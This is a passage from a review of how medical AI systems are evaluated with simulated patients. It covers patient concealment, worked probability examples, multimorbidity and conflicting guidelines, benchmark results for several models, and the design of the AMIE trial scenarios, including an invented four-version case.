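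Almost all this evidence is about people talking to human clinicians, and people may behave differently with an AI system. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* describes earlier research as divided: people who think they are talking to a computer often worry less about being judged, but in health care they may also trust it less. In *Do patients prefer a human doctor, artificial intelligence, or a blend*, disclosure scores were highest for a human doctor, lower for a doctor working with an AI system and lowest for an AI system alone.

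People who disclose more don't always answer more accurately. *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes* reviewed 20 studies of surveys about sexual behaviour in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. People were more likely to report multiple partners or forced sex to a computer than to an interviewer. But in five comparisons that checked answers against biological markers, three showed no difference in accuracy, one found answers given to the computer more accurate, and one found answers given to the interviewer more accurate. So it isn't clear whether a simulated patient should be more or less guarded with an AI system than with a doctor.

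### How a competent clinician checks a history

The simplest method is to ask in a way that makes the truth easy to tell. With the man who has angina, a doctor might say, "Many men with heart trouble also take tablets for erections. I ask everyone, because they can be dangerous with the spray I'd like to give you." This presents taking the tablets as common and gives a medical reason for the question. The reason also helps with patients who didn't think the fact mattered.

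Next, the doctor can ask again in another way. "Do you drink much?" lets the patient decide what "much" means, so a heavy drinker can sincerely answer no. "What did you drink last weekend?" is harder to misunderstand. To date a symptom, the doctor can refer to an event the patient remembers, for example by asking whether the tightness was already there at Christmas. Suggesting a long list of symptoms can be counterproductive, because the patient may agree to one he never had.

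There is some evidence that an extra question helps. *Psychometric properties of measures of substance use* (Santos, Strathdee and colleagues, 2020) cites a pooled analysis of short screening questions in primary care. Single questions identified 54% of people with an alcohol use disorder and wrongly flagged 13% of people without one. Pairs of questions identified 87% and wrongly flagged 20%. However, asking standard screening questions is not quite the same as asking a patient again after they have just said no.

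*The Clinical Impact of Patient Embarrassment in Gynecology* describes patients who raise their most embarrassing concern only as they are leaving, when the doctor has no time to deal with it. A doctor who asks "Is there anything else?" halfway through the visit still has time to change the plan. If an AI system ends the conversation as soon as it has a likely diagnosis, the patient may never mention the concern.

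If doubt remains, the doctor can check other sources. A pharmacy record would list a prescription for sildenafil but might miss tablets that the man bought online. His wife might know about them, although he may have hidden them from her too, and the doctor should get his permission before asking her. Blood and urine tests can check some claims, such as those about alcohol, but a primary care doctor would not normally have a test for sildenafil.

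Finally, the doctor can choose a plan that is safe even if the answer is false. For this man, that could mean leaving out the nitrate spray for now and relying on a daily beta blocker, a medicine that slows the heart and makes attacks less frequent. If the doctor does prescribe the spray, the patient needs a clear warning about sildenafil whatever he has said, because he can follow it without admitting anything. If the doctor leaves out the spray and the patient was telling the truth, he goes home without the quickest relief for an attack. The right amount of caution depends on how likely the lie is and how much harm it could do.

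### How much a denial is worth: an example with numbers

A doctor is considering methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis that can damage the liver, especially in people who drink heavily. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the doctor's patients are heavy drinkers, that half of them deny it when asked, and that all the patients who aren't heavy drinkers truthfully deny it.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 drink heavily, and 100 of those 200 deny it. The 800 who don't drink heavily also deny it, which makes 900 denials. A patient who denies heavy drinking therefore has an 11% chance (100 out of 900) of being a heavy drinker. The denial is useful because it lowers the chance from 20%, but it doesn't bring it close to zero. The calculation is the same whether the 100 are lying or have miscounted their drinks.

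The doctor then orders a blood test that is positive in 50% of heavy drinkers and 10% of other people, so a positive result is five times as likely in a heavy drinker.

| Patients who deny heavy drinking | Heavy drinkers | Others | Chance of heavy drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 100 | 800 | 11% |
| Positive result | 50 | 80 | 38% |
| Negative result | 50 | 720 | 6% |

A shortcut is to use odds. Before the test, the odds of heavy drinking are 100 to 800, or 1 to 8. Multiplying them by five gives 5 to 8, which is a probability of 5 in 13, or 38%.

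Most patients who deny heavy drinking and then test positive have told the truth, so a doctor who accused them all of lying would usually be wrong. But a 38% chance that the patient drinks heavily is too high to ignore before starting methotrexate. The doctor could explain the result, ask again, repeat the test and meanwhile treat the joints with a medicine that is less harmful to the liver. If the patient was truthful, the main drawback is a delay of a few weeks.

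A negative result isn't conclusive either, since half of the heavy drinkers who denied it also test negative. Some real tests miss just as many. *Diagnostic sensitivity of carbohydrate deficient transferrin in heavy drinkers* reports that a standard blood marker missed 26 of 52 patients who had openly reported heavy drinking. PEth did better in a study of 116 patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis, cited by Rady and Cotter. It detected 83% of those who drank excessively and correctly gave negative results for 81% of the rest. With those figures in the example, a positive result would mean a 35% chance of heavy drinking, slightly lower than with the original figures. A negative result would lower the chance to 3%, which is much more reassuring.

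The answer also depends on how common heavy drinking is among the patients. In a clinic where half of them drink heavily, and all else is the same, a patient who denies it would still have a 33% chance of being a heavy drinker, and a positive test would raise that to 71%. Under-reporting also varies between groups. *The global burden of metabolic and alcohol-associated liver disease (MetALD)* cites a Danish study that compared people's reported drinking with their PEth levels. Of the participants at risk of liver disease because of alcohol, 39.5% had understated their drinking, compared with 11.1% of those at risk for metabolic reasons such as obesity.

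The example assumes that heavy drinkers who deny it test positive as often as those who admit it, although those who deny it might drink less. It also leaves out asking again. If a second, gentler question led half of the 100 to admit their drinking, the doctor would find as many heavy drinkers as the blood test does, without the test's 80 false alarms. Patients who still denied it would have a 6% chance of being heavy drinkers, about the same as after a negative test. It is unknown whether a second question would work that well, but asking it takes less than a minute.

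### Cases that strain the definitions

A woman with dementia says that she took her tablets this morning. She didn't, but she can't remember whether she did, so she has filled the gap with what usually happens. Doctors call this confabulation. Under the definitions above, she is sincerely wrong, rather than lying or leaving out information, because she gives an answer and believes it.

But tomorrow she may say the same thing and happen to be right. The philosopher Bernecker (2017) argues that confabulation is defined by the lack of the right causal link between a statement and the past, so a confabulated answer can be true. The definitions would then count her history as accurate, but a doctor would be unwise to rely on it. Asking her again may only bring the same confident answer, so it is better to count the tablets left in the box or ask whoever looks after her.

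When a relative answers for the patient, the doctor has to consider two people's knowledge and intentions. Suppose the wife of the man with angina says, "He only takes vitamins," and he says nothing. She is sincerely wrong, and he is concealing his sildenafil, perhaps more from her than from the doctor. Asking her again won't help, but speaking to him alone might. With a baby, the parents' account is the only history. Only the parent who mentioned the porridge could clear up the contradiction, unless someone else had fed the child.

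People with Munchausen syndrome invent an illness instead of hiding one. Millard (2016) quotes a definition of the syndrome as intentionally producing or feigning signs or symptoms out of a psychological need to be a patient. The usual checks may not expose their lies. Some make themselves ill, so their abnormal test results are real and seem to confirm the story. The patient who moved his abnormal reflex to the other foot during Barrows's examination likewise made the physical examination unreliable as a check on his history. In such cases the doctor needs evidence that the patient doesn't control, such as records from other hospitals.

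## Several conditions at once and the trade-offs in treating them

Some patients are hard to treat even when everything they tell the doctor is true and the doctor knows exactly what is wrong with them. An invented example is a 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets blood clots form in the heart. A clot that travels to her brain would cause a stroke. She also has moderate chronic kidney disease and painful arthritis in both knees. Three years ago, while she was taking ibuprofen for her knees, a stomach ulcer bled so badly that she needed a transfusion. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, would lower her risk of a stroke but make another bleed more likely. Ibuprofen eases her knee pain but is bad for her stomach and kidneys.

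### Multimorbidity and three related terms

The woman has multimorbidity, which means two or more long-term conditions in one person. "Comorbidity", a word Alvan Feinstein coined in 1970, means any additional condition in a patient who has the "index disease", the one under study. A cardiologist would call her atrial fibrillation the index disease and her kidney disease a comorbidity, while a kidney specialist would do the reverse. Her family doctor has to treat both, and Valderas, Mercer and Fortin (2011), in *Research on patients with multiple health conditions*, note that family medicine readily adopted "multimorbidity" because the term gives no condition priority.

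A complication is a problem that a disease or its treatment causes. A stroke would be a complication of her atrial fibrillation, and the bleed was probably a complication of taking ibuprofen.

Researchers don't always distinguish "comorbidity" from "multimorbidity". Almirall and Fortin (2013), in *The coexistence of terms to describe the presence of multiple concurrent diseases*, checked 866 abstracts on comorbidity and found no index disease in 17% of them. About half of the publications that used "multimorbidity" did not define it. According to *Psychiatric readmissions and their association with physical comorbidity*, one accepted meaning of comorbidity includes a condition caused by another condition, so the term also overlaps with "complication". Readers of an AI study should therefore check which patients the word covers. Kesmen and colleagues, for example, use "multimorbidity" and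 "comorbidity" interchangeably.

Polypharmacy means taking many medicines, most often five or more. *Appropriateness over Numbers* reports that a 2017 review by Masnoon, Shakib and colleagues, *What is polypharmacy?*, found 138 definitions and related terms in 110 studies. It also describes the threshold of five as a convention with no biological basis. Someone with several diseases may need six medicines, while someone else taking four may need only two. *Prevalence and factors associated with polypharmacy* therefore distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate polypharmacy. Adding a medicine to a long list isn't necessarily a mistake, so a test of an AI system has to consider what the medicine is for.

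### How conditions and treatments conflict

A drug for one disease can make another worse. Ibuprofen reduces blood flow to the kidneys, which matters little to a healthy adult but can do lasting damage to someone whose kidneys already work poorly. The kidneys also clear many drugs from the body, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level in someone with kidney disease.

Two drugs can also conflict with each other, as the nitrate spray and sildenafil do in the man with angina. Sometimes a treatment causes a problem that also needs treatment. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, tested AI systems on the case of a 76-year-old woman who took aspirin after a brief interruption of blood flow to her brain. The aspirin gave her an ulcer, and the acid-reducing drug she then needed made her osteoporosis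 worse. The preferred solution was to replace the aspirin, which had started the sequence.

One disease can hide another. A man with bad knees may never walk fast enough to bring on angina, so he truthfully tells the doctor that he has no chest pain. A woman with atrial fibrillation might feel tired and short of breath, which her heart rhythm would explain, but a slowly bleeding ulcer could cause the same symptoms by making her anaemic. If she has an ulcer and the doctor stops at the first explanation and prescribes an anticoagulant, the bleeding will get worse.

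Even when no two treatments conflict, a patient can have too many to manage. They have to buy each medicine and take it at the right time, and each disease brings its own appointments, blood tests and diet. A patient who can't keep up will drop something, and it may not be the least important thing.

Finally, patients with the same diseases may want different things. The multimorbidity guideline from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, advises doctors to ask patients about their goals. Its examples include staying independent, preventing a specific outcome such as a stroke, reducing harm from medicines and living longer. A treatment that serves one of these goals can work against another.

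### Why guidelines for single diseases add up badly

Most clinical guidelines cover the treatment of one disease, so a doctor whose patient has five could, in principle, follow five guidelines at once. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) applied the guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease that makes breathing difficult). They made her treatment as simple and cheap as the guidelines allowed, choosing generic drugs and the fewest daily doses.

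She still ended up with 12 medicines, taken in 19 doses a day at five different times. They would have cost her $406 a month without insurance. She also had 14 other things to do, including exercise, foot care and following a diet. Naproxen for her arthritis could raise her blood pressure and weaken the diuretic that was meant to lower it. Taking naproxen with the aspirin in her diabetes plan made bleeding more likely. The calcium for her bones could interfere with alendronate, which was also for her bones, unless she took them at different times. If diabetes had damaged the nerves in her feet, she might have had to avoid the weight-bearing exercise recommended for her osteoporosis.

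Boyd and colleagues also reviewed guidelines for nine common diseases. Four addressed older people with several conditions, and none discussed the total burden of treatment. They worried most that American insurers would pay doctors according to how closely they followed such guidelines, which would penalise a doctor who had good reasons to leave something out. Marking an AI system against a checklist carries the same risk. If the checklist simply combines five guidelines, the system gets the highest score for prescribing all 12 medicines.

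One imaginary patient can't show how common these conflicts are, and her conditions may have been chosen because they clash. Dumbreck, Flynn and colleagues (2015) made this criticism of earlier studies in *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions*. They listed the drugs that NICE recommended for type 2 diabetes, depression and heart failure, then systematically checked whether each could cause serious problems with 11 other common conditions or with the drugs NICE recommended for those conditions.

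| Guideline | Conflicts between a drug and another disease | Of these, with chronic kidney disease | Potentially serious interactions between drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 32 | 27 | 133 |
| Depression | 6 | 6 | 89 |
| Heart failure | 10 | 10 | 111 |

Conflicts between a drug and another disease were fairly rare except in patients with kidney disease. This is partly because kidney disease was the only condition for which Dumbreck and colleagues counted warnings to change the dose. These warnings made up about half of the 43 kidney conflicts. Without them, kidney disease would still account for 21 of the remaining 26 conflicts.

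Interactions between drugs were much more common, and the guidelines hardly mentioned them. The heart failure guideline discussed none of its 111 interactions. But "potentially serious" describes how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is, and many of these drugs are for a minority of patients. The guidelines also date from 2006 to 2011, so the numbers would be different today. Specialists in one disease still write most guidelines, so the reason for the conflicts remains. Listing every interaction would make a guideline too long to use, so Dumbreck and colleagues suggested interactive tools instead. Computers should be good at checking a long list of drugs against a long list of diseases.

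NICE warns that the evidence behind guidelines often comes from people who don't have multimorbidity and take fewer medicines. Those people may benefit more from a treatment than someone with several diseases, especially if the treatment is meant to prevent something years from now. NICE also says that the benefit of each extra preventive medicine may shrink as the patient takes more of them. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of a heart attack and each of three drugs would cut the remaining risk by a quarter. The first drug lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.75 and the third by 2.8, though the third can have as many side effects as the first.

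NICE advises reviewing all of a patient's treatments together and considering what could be stopped as well as what could be started. For example, it says doctors should discuss stopping a bisphosphonate (a type of osteoporosis drug that includes alendronate) after three years, because there is no consistent evidence that taking it for another three years helps. NICE recommends this approach for everyone who takes 15 or more regular medicines and suggests considering it for those who take 10 to 14. It gives doctors questions to ask and leaves the answer to the doctor and patient, which is sensible in a clinic but gives the author of a test less to mark against.

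### Should the woman take an anticoagulant?

The AVERROES trial compared the anticoagulant apixaban with aspirin in people with atrial fibrillation for whom warfarin, the older anticoagulant, was unsuitable. Eikelboom, Connolly and colleagues (2012) analysed the results for the 1,697 participants who, like the woman, had moderate chronic kidney disease. Each year, 5.6% of those on aspirin had a stroke or a clot that blocked an artery elsewhere, compared with 1.8% on apixaban. Each year, 2.2% of those on aspirin and 2.5% of those on apixaban had a major bleed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

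Among 1,000 such patients, apixaban would prevent 38 strokes a year (counting the other clots as strokes) and cause three more major bleeds. These figures clearly favor apixaban, but they may not apply to her, because the trial left out people with a recent serious bleed or a high risk of bleeding. The trial also compared apixaban with aspirin, which causes bleeding too, so it understates the harm from apixaban for a doctor choosing between apixaban and no such drug.

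The doctor therefore has to estimate. This example assumes that her old ulcer triples the bleeding rate on apixaban to 75 in 1,000, that 40 in 1,000 would bleed with neither apixaban nor aspirin, and that going back to ibuprofen would double either figure. The table takes its stroke rates from the trial and uses the aspirin rate as the rate without an anticoagulant. The true stroke rate without aspirin is probably a little higher.

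| Each year, out of 1,000 patients like her | Strokes | Major bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| No anticoagulant, no ibuprofen | 56 | 40 |
| Apixaban, no ibuprofen | 18 | 75 |
| No anticoagulant, with ibuprofen | 56 | 80 |
| Apixaban with ibuprofen | 18 | 150 |

If she avoids ibuprofen, apixaban prevents 38 strokes and causes 35 bleeds. These numbers are close, so the decision depends on how bad each outcome would be for her. Apixaban is the better choice if she thinks a stroke is at least 0.92 times as bad as a major bleed (35 divided by 38). Most people would probably consider a stroke at least that bad, because it often leaves lasting disability, while a stomach bleed usually heals. If she also takes ibuprofen, apixaban causes 70 bleeds instead of 35, and she would have to consider a stroke at least 1.84 times as bad as a bleed for apixaban to be the better choice.

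Suppose she nursed her husband after a stroke and thinks a stroke would be five times as bad as a bleed. She should then take apixaban whether or not she takes ibuprofen. If she instead lives alone, far from a hospital, and remembers her bleed as the worst night of her life, she might think a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke. She should then decline apixaban whether or not she takes ibuprofen. If she thinks a stroke is one and a half times as bad as a bleed, she should take apixaban only if she doesn't take ibuprofen. Whether she should take apixaban for her heart then depends on how her knees are treated, which a cardiologist might never ask about.

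She may also care more about walking than about either risk. Her doctor could then suggest an anti-inflammatory gel, exercises or a knee operation before accepting the danger of ibuprofen tablets. The doctor could also add a drug that reduces stomach acid. If it halved all the bleeding figures, apixaban without ibuprofen would cause about 18 extra bleeds instead of 35. Even the patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a stroke would then have a slight reason to take apixaban.

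The calculation covers only one year and counts all strokes as equally bad, and its bleeding rates are guesses. A doctor who believed the patient's ulcer had healed for good would use lower rates and recommend apixaban more firmly. Whatever the figures, a good plan has to deal with her heart, stomach, kidneys and knees together, and the doctor has to ask her what she most wants to avoid.

### AI models tend to find one disease and miss the others

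An AI system can't weigh two treatments against each other if it has found only one of the diseases. CLIMB, a benchmark by Kesmen and colleagues, tests whether a model can find every condition a patient has. They added one or two unrelated complaints to each case, like those a real patient might mention. Half of the 1,600 cases come from a decision tool for sick children in primary care, and half from a collection of invented records covering all ages. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and opening complaint and can ask up to 20 questions before it answers.

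None of the six models named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of conversations in either half. Like GPT-5.6's, their scores fell as the number of conditions rose, and telling them how many conditions to look for did not solve the problem. A conventional test that gives credit for one correct diagnosis would make the patients with four conditions look the easiest, because the models named at least one condition more often when a patient had more of them.

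Kesmen and colleagues then ran experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6, to find out where the other diagnoses were lost. In one, every patient had two equally severe conditions, and the conversation opened with findings from only one. GPT-5.6 identified that condition about twice as often as the other. Doctors call this anchoring, or holding on to the first explanation. When the opening included symptoms that both conditions can cause, GPT-5.6 found the second condition in 51% of cases, up from 37%, but it named both in only 32%, up from 27%.

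Asking more questions didn't help much. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue until it had asked 20 questions, it found an average of 1.4 correct diagnoses in patients with three conditions and 1.9 in patients with four. Most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. In another experiment, a simple decision tree asked fewer questions than GPT-5.6 and got more information from each. But poor questioning was only part of the problem, because GPT-5.6 still missed second conditions when it received the tree's answers or the complete record.

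One possible explanation is that the models reason as if only one diagnosis could be true. This makes sense when a doctor is looking for the single cause of a symptom, because a higher chance of angina then means a lower chance of acid reflux. But a patient can have both, in which case evidence for angina is no reason to rule out reflux. Kesmen and colleagues show mathematically that a reasoner who makes this mistake would behave much as GPT-5.6 did. They had instructed the models not to stop at one diagnosis, so a simple reminder is evidently not enough.

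The results can't show that doctors would do better, because no doctors took the test. The statistical model that beat GPT-5.6 had the advantage of being trained on almost 80,000 cases from the same generator. The anchoring result is more convincing than the overall scores because it compares how well the same model handled two equally severe conditions in the same patients.

### Treating each disease separately

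A model may have a complete list of a patient's diseases and still treat them one at a time. To avoid this, it has to detect when two sound recommendations conflict. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, tested this skill on 12 Chinese guidelines about SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys.

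Their own system uses a language model to turn each recommendation into a rule, such as "if the patient has kidney disease, recommend the drug". A logic program then checks whether one patient could meet the conditions of two rules that give opposite instructions. After correcting the rules by hand, Xie and Du found 2,594 conflicts. Only 37 involved opposite advice about exactly the same group of patients. In another 115, advice for a small group contradicted advice for a larger group that included it. The other 2,442 (94%) affected only patients who belonged to two different groups at once. For example, one guideline may reasonably recommend the drug for kidney disease while another reasonably advises against it for low blood pressure, so a patient with both conditions gets contradictory advice.

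Xie and Du also asked ordinary language models how pairs of recommendations were related. The models found only 8 to 18% of the conflicts. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.298, where 1 would mean finding every conflict without a false alarm. The system with the logic program scored 0.861, even without the manual corrections.

The comparison favours the logic program, because Xie and Du built the test set from its output. Clinical experts corrected that output, but any conflict the program missed was unlikely to get into the test. The program also counts a conflict whenever a patient could have both conditions, however rare the combination. Even so, the models' low score suggests that giving an AI system the relevant guidelines may not be enough to make it safe. If the model doesn't detect a conflict between guidelines, it may simply follow one of them.

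Wu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked models for complete treatment plans. One of their four cases resembles that of the woman with atrial fibrillation. A 70-year-old man with kidney disease and high blood pressure, who already takes five medicines including aspirin, develops atrial fibrillation. The preferred plan is to replace the aspirin with an anticoagulant like apixaban and add a drug to control his heart rhythm. He can't safely take a beta blocker, a common choice for atrial fibrillation, because it might interact with a medicine he already takes.

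When asked only for a plan, the four models raised the number of medicines from five to seven or eight. Every plan introduced at least one new drug interaction, and none removed the existing conflict between a drug and a disease. Wu and colleagues then had the models list the treatment goals and existing conflicts before prescribing. The new plans contained five or six medicines, and three of the four models removed the existing conflict. The models seem to have had enough information to detect it, but they didn't check for it without explicit instructions.

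Wu and colleagues had expected a third version to do better still. In it, the model played a family doctor who could call in specialists, played by the same model, to discuss each conflict for up to five rounds. The team did no better overall than the single doctor working in steps, possibly because copies of one model lack the differences in knowledge that make a meeting between a cardiologist and a kidney specialist useful. The team helped most in the case of a man who needed urgent surgery two months after receiving a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open). One model's team worked out how to protect the stent while he was off one of his medicines, which the same model had failed to do alone.

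### Missed goals and needless medicines

Most of the errors Wu and colleagues found were omissions. Even the best plans for the man with atrial fibrillation met only three of his four treatment goals, no more than his original plan. Several models could add or remove a drug but rarely swapped one for another. For the woman with the ulcer, only one of the four models, Qwen2.5, suggested replacing her aspirin.

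Qwen2.5 still got only two of seven points for completeness in that case. The scoring also counted the steps of two alternative plans, so a model that proposed only the best plan lost points for leaving out the others. This is reasonable if the system should give a doctor every option, but it understates how good the advice was for the patient. The study used only four cases and models as old as GPT-4o, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes models make than of how often current models make them.

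Many plans were also incomplete in GeriMedBench, a larger and more recent test that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity*. Its 76 cases are based on Korean and Japanese guidance about medicines for older people. Each case leaves out facts that affect which medicines are safe, and the AI system can ask up to three questions. It then has to say which medicine to give, which to avoid, what to be careful about and what the alternatives are. The plan counts as fully correct only if every part is right.

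Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 7.9% of the plans fully right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 5.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 2.6%. ATLAS, a system that Wang and colleagues built for this task, got 23.7%. The researchers also tested Gemini and ATLAS on two sets of cases in which nothing was hidden.

| Fully correct plans | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| One disease, all facts given (612 cases) | 92.6% | 94.1% |
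| Several diseases, all facts given (201 cases) | 38.3% | 92.0% |
| Several diseases, some facts hidden (76 cases, GeriMedBench) | 7.9% | 23.7% |

Gemini did almost as well as ATLAS, the specialised system, when patients had one disease and far worse when they had several. This fits the idea that combining treatments is harder than knowing each one, but the sets of patients also differ in other ways. The systems chose from a list of candidate medicines for the patients with one disease, and each set draws on different guidelines. For the same reason, the drop between the last two rows can't be attributed to the hidden facts alone. ATLAS also worked from a structured version of the relevant guidelines, while Gemini relied on what it had learned in training.

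Despite the low scores, the automatic marking on GeriMedBench found no unsafe recommendations from GPT-5 or Claude and two from Gemini. In the 201 cases with nothing hidden, GPT-5 identified 99% of the medicines that patients should avoid, but scored only 49 out of 100 for suggesting safer alternatives and 41 for pointing out what needed caution. A doctor who received such advice about the woman's knees would learn that ibuprofen is a bad idea but might not learn what to give her instead. If she gets no other relief, she may well buy ibuprofen herself.

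Three clinicians also compared plans from Gemini and ATLAS in 40 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred ATLAS in 28 cases and Gemini in five, but their ratings were closer than the automatic scores. For clinical correctness, ATLAS averaged 4.1 out of 5 and Gemini 3.8. The clinicians judged two of Gemini's plans and one of ATLAS's to be potentially unsafe. Many plans that failed the strict marking were evidently still useful to a doctor.

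None of these tests checks whether a model would find out what matters most to the patient. The man with atrial fibrillation didn't want the regular blood tests that warfarin requires, but the case description included that preference, so the models didn't have to ask about it. In GeriMedBench, the correct answers come from guidelines and don't depend on the patient's priorities, so a system could get full marks without finding out whether the woman was more afraid of a stroke or of another bleed.

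## How clinicians write the scenarios

Whoever writes a scenario has to decide what the patient knows, which questions will bring out each fact, and what a good doctor should then do. The AMIE trial is a useful example because Google published every scenario in it.

### Fifty conditions, two scenarios each

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin and colleagues) compares AMIE with primary care doctors on 100 scenarios. Clinicians in Canada prepared half of the scenarios, and clinicians in India prepared the other half. The scenarios cover 50 conditions, ten in each of five areas: the heart and circulation; the lungs and airways; women's health and urology; digestion; and the nerves, muscles and joints. Many of the conditions are common, such as high blood pressure, asthma and migraine. A few are rarer, such as Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, in which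 the heart has an extra electrical pathway from birth.

The 100 scenarios come in pairs, one pair for each condition. In the trial's supplement, Liévin and colleagues explain that one scenario in each pair is made harder by inconsistent information, multimorbidity or both.

The two scenarios in a pair differ both in difficulty and in how the patient presents. If AMIE did worse on the harder of the two atrial fibrillation cases, the cause could be the added difficulty or the different presentation. Across 50 pairs, the effects of differences in presentation should partly cancel out.

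Each condition also comes with two guidelines, one from NICE and one from BMJ Best Practice, a British reference service for doctors. The NICE guidelines don't always closely match the condition. Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome has the same NICE guideline as atrial fibrillation. Phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that releases adrenaline-like hormones, has the NICE guideline on high blood pressure, one of its symptoms.

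A single pair of guidelines is a bigger problem when a patient has several diseases. Liévin and colleagues point out that treatment may then require at least one guideline for each disease, but their table lists only the pair for the main condition. AMIE and the doctors could look up the other diseases, since they could search a library of 627 guidelines and name up to three from each publisher. They still had to decide for themselves what to do when two guidelines disagreed.

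The researchers used another 20 scenarios, on ten conditions, to choose AMIE's settings and to give the specialists who would rate the trial some practice. One of *Nature*'s referees asked whether these scenarios overlapped with the 100 in the trial, and the researchers replied in the *Peer Review File* that they did not. No scenario is in both sets, but four conditions are: high blood pressure, asthma, urinary infection and COPD. For three of these, the guidelines are also the same. Any advantage to AMIE was probably small, since the four conditions account for only eight of the 100 scenarios.

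### What the patient actor receives

The actor's notes begin with the patient's name, age, sex, ethnic background, home, lifestyle, family, job, travel and family medical history. The rest changes from visit to visit and includes an opening line, facts to share only if the doctor explicitly asks, past illnesses and operations, current and earlier medicines, allergies, and the patient's worries, hopes and questions.

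*Detailed view of two sample scenarios* gives the notes for the woman with rheumatoid arthritis whom neither AMIE nor the doctor asked about smoking at the first visit. She is an accountant. Her scenario comes from the Canadian half of the set, but she lives in Nottingham, which suits the British guidelines. Because the consultation takes place by text, she supplies her own measurements, such as a heart rate of 72 from her tracker and a blood pressure of 122/80 from a pharmacy. She has no second disease, and her notes contain no instruction for the actor to lie.

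| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for coming | Joint pain in fingers and feet | The pain has continued | Pain control |
| Current medicines | Ibuprofen when needed | Ibuprofen 400 mg when needed | Methotrexate, prednisone, and ibuprofen 600 mg when needed |
| One of her questions | Does she need any tests? | What other treatments can she try? | Can the disease lead to other complications? |
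| If the last visit went off plan | Does not apply | She may have gone to an emergency department, which ordered the tests | No alternative given |

The last row deals with a problem that single-visit scenarios don't have. The second visit is about the results of blood tests and X-rays, but the doctor might not have ordered any at the first. The notes therefore suggest that the patient became worried and went to an emergency department, where someone else ordered the tests. Every candidate then starts the second visit from the same point, which makes the scores easier to compare.

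This arrangement also keeps a mistake from affecting later visits. A doctor who forgets to order the tests can lose marks for the first visit but gets the results at the second anyway. By the third visit the patient is taking methotrexate and worrying about the complications of rheumatoid arthritis, so a doctor who had missed the disease would learn of it from her. The evaluation can measure how good each visit's plan is, but not how a bad first plan would have affected the patient over time.

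A fixed story can also contradict what happened at an earlier visit. In the notes for the second visit, the woman says she has kept a pain diary "as you suggested", although neither AMIE nor the doctor had suggested one. The same actor played her with both, so the error was at least the same for each.

### The reference plan

Each visit has a three-part reference plan that covers what to check during the conversation, which tests to order, and what treatment or advice to give. AMIE's own plans have the same three parts. Liévin and colleagues give the examples of asking about recent travel, ordering a chest X-ray and prescribing an antibiotic. The first part is especially important when a patient withholds something, because a plan containing only tests and drugs would not show that the doctor should have asked about it.

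Even a careful reference plan is only one possible good answer. Liévin and colleagues acknowledge that two doctors given the same information about the same patient may decide differently, and that there is often no single best plan.

Liévin and colleagues also found it hard to use the reference plans for automatic marking. While choosing AMIE's settings, they had another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare AMIE's plans with the reference plans on criteria such as safety and agreement with guidelines. On average, it chose AMIE's plans between 75% and 95% of the time. The reference plans may have been too brief, but the researchers note that AI judges are also known to favour text written by AI. In the trial itself, specialist physicians did the rating.

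### One patient in four versions

The AMIE pairs can't separate the effects of the two difficulties for any one condition, because each condition has only two scenarios. Writing four versions of the same case would make this possible, as in the invented set below, which adapts the case of the 76-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation.

A nurse noticed the patient's irregular pulse, an ECG confirmed atrial fibrillation, and she has come to discuss treatment. The diagnosis is already settled, so the scenario tests management. She already takes bisoprolol, a beta blocker, and the doctor has her blood results from last week. Her knee problem is a twist from six weeks ago rather than arthritis, which is a long-term condition and would give even the base version multimorbidity.

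In all four versions, she mentions early on that her knee hurts, and she treats it with tablets from the supermarket. The tablets are paracetamol, which is safe for her, in versions 1 and 3, and ibuprofen in versions 2 and 4. Versions 3 and 4 add moderate kidney disease and a stomach ulcer that bled badly three years ago, and she freely tells the doctor about both.

The actor in versions 2 and 4 gets this disclosure rule:

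> For your knee, you take two tablets three times a day from a box marked "muscle pain relief". You don't know that they contain ibuprofen. Don't bring them up yourself. If the doctor asks what medicines you take, name only the bisoprolol. If the doctor asks whether you take ibuprofen, say no. If the doctor asks what you take for the knee, or whether you buy any tablets yourself, describe the box. If the doctor asks what is in the tablets, read "ibuprofen 200 mg" from the label.

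The rule for versions 1 and 3 is the same except that the label reads "paracetamol 500 mg", so the patient's answers are identical until someone asks about the label. She sincerely believes she is not taking ibuprofen, so asking her about it directly gets a false answer, while a more open question about her knee leads to the truth. Her mistake also explains why she takes ibuprofen despite having once had a bleeding ulcer. The hospital told her never to take it again, and she thinks she is following that advice.

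The right plan is different in each version:

| Version | Reference plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Neither difficulty | Start apixaban and explain that it lowers her risk of a stroke |
| 2. Hidden ibuprofen | Stop the ibuprofen, switch to paracetamol for the knee, and start apixaban |
| 3. Added conditions | Ask whether she is more afraid of a stroke or another bleed. If a stroke, start apixaban at a dose that suits her kidneys, with a drug that reduces stomach acid |
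| 4. Both | As in version 3, but stop the ibuprofen first, switch to paracetamol, and repeat the kidney test a few weeks later |

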